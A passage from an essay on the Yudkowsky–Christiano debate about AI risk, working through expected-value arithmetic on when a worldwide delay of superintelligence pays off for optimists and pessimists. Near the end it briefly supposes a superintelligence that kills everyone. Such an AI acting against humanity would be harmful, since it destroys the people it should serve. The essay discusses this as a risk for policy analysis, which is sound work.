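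Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" announcement recommends the same measure, although many readers took it as advice to give up.

Both men also warn against planning for a conveniently easy world. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance of success, made up of ten separate lucky breaks that each contribute half a point. If she bets on one of them and doubles the chance that it saves everybody, the total rises to 5.5%. General work that improves the overall odds by a fifth would raise the total to 5.9%, and it would also help if the lucky break turned out to be one she had not thought of.

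A commenter who agreed with most of Christiano's post thought this advice went too far. He saw nothing wrong with choosing some of the easier worlds and making sure people survive in those, provided the researcher actually expects them. Christiano's warning applies best to someone who adopts an assumption because her plan would fail without it.

### When a delay is worth its cost

Suppose failure is worth nothing and a government can delay the building of superintelligence. Delay has a cost, because an aligned superintelligence might cure diseases that will kill people in the meantime. If the delay uses up a fraction *c* of the value of success, and raises the chance of success from *p* to *q*, it pays when

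*q*(1 − *c*) > *p*

The chance of success therefore has to rise by more than *pc*/(1 − *c*). If the delay reduces the value of success by 5%, somebody who initially puts the chance at 50% needs a gain of more than 2.6 percentage points to justify it, while somebody who puts it at 5% needs more than 0.26 points. The pessimist needs only a tenth of the gain because the delay loses him something only if the problem is solved, which he thinks is a tenth as likely.

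Suppose both people think a delay would raise the odds of success by 10%. The optimist's estimate of the chance of success would rise from 50% to 52.4%, slightly less than he needs to justify the delay, and the pessimist's would rise from 5% to 5.5%, comfortably more than he needs. So the pessimist should accept the delay and the optimist should refuse it. If they thought the delay would raise the odds by 20%, both should accept it. The two can therefore support the same delay without agreeing on the chance of success.

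The optimist and the pessimist may disagree much more about how long the delay should last. Suppose each year of delay reduces the remaining value by 1%. The optimist starts with a 50% chance of success and thinks each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining chance of failure. He should delay for about 17 years, when he expects the chance of success to be 92%. The pessimist starts with a 5% chance of success and thinks each year of research removes only 0.5% of the remaining chance of failure. He should delay for about 70 years, and even then he would expect only a 33% chance of success.

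Slow progress justifies a longer delay only up to a point. If the pessimist thought a year of research removed just 0.04% of the chance of failure, even the first year of delay would lose more than it gained. Yudkowsky's low opinion of the field's present work is therefore not an argument for delay by itself. He also needs his belief that people would eventually find the methods in the textbook from the future, and a reason to expect better research in the extra years than the field does now.

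The calculation leaves out the value of the extra years people would live during a delay. Someone certain that superintelligence will kill everyone therefore has a strong reason to postpone it even if no research gets done in that time.

The calculation also assumes that the delay applies to everyone, as it would under the worldwide halt Yudkowsky wants. In 2022, Christiano considered such agreements difficult and pointed out that governments have often failed to cooperate even when the stakes were clear. But he still thought the chance of restricting powerful computers through ordinary political work was much higher than the chance Yudkowsky gave of humanity surviving.

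A campaign for delay can be worthwhile even if it will probably fail. If it had a one in ten chance of securing the delay each person wants, and did no harm if it failed, it would raise the expected outcome from 50% to about 53% of the full value of success by the optimist's figures, and from 5% to about 6% by the pessimist's. Both people would want the same policy for the first seventeen years, and in that time they could find out whether research was removing close to a tenth of the remaining danger each year.
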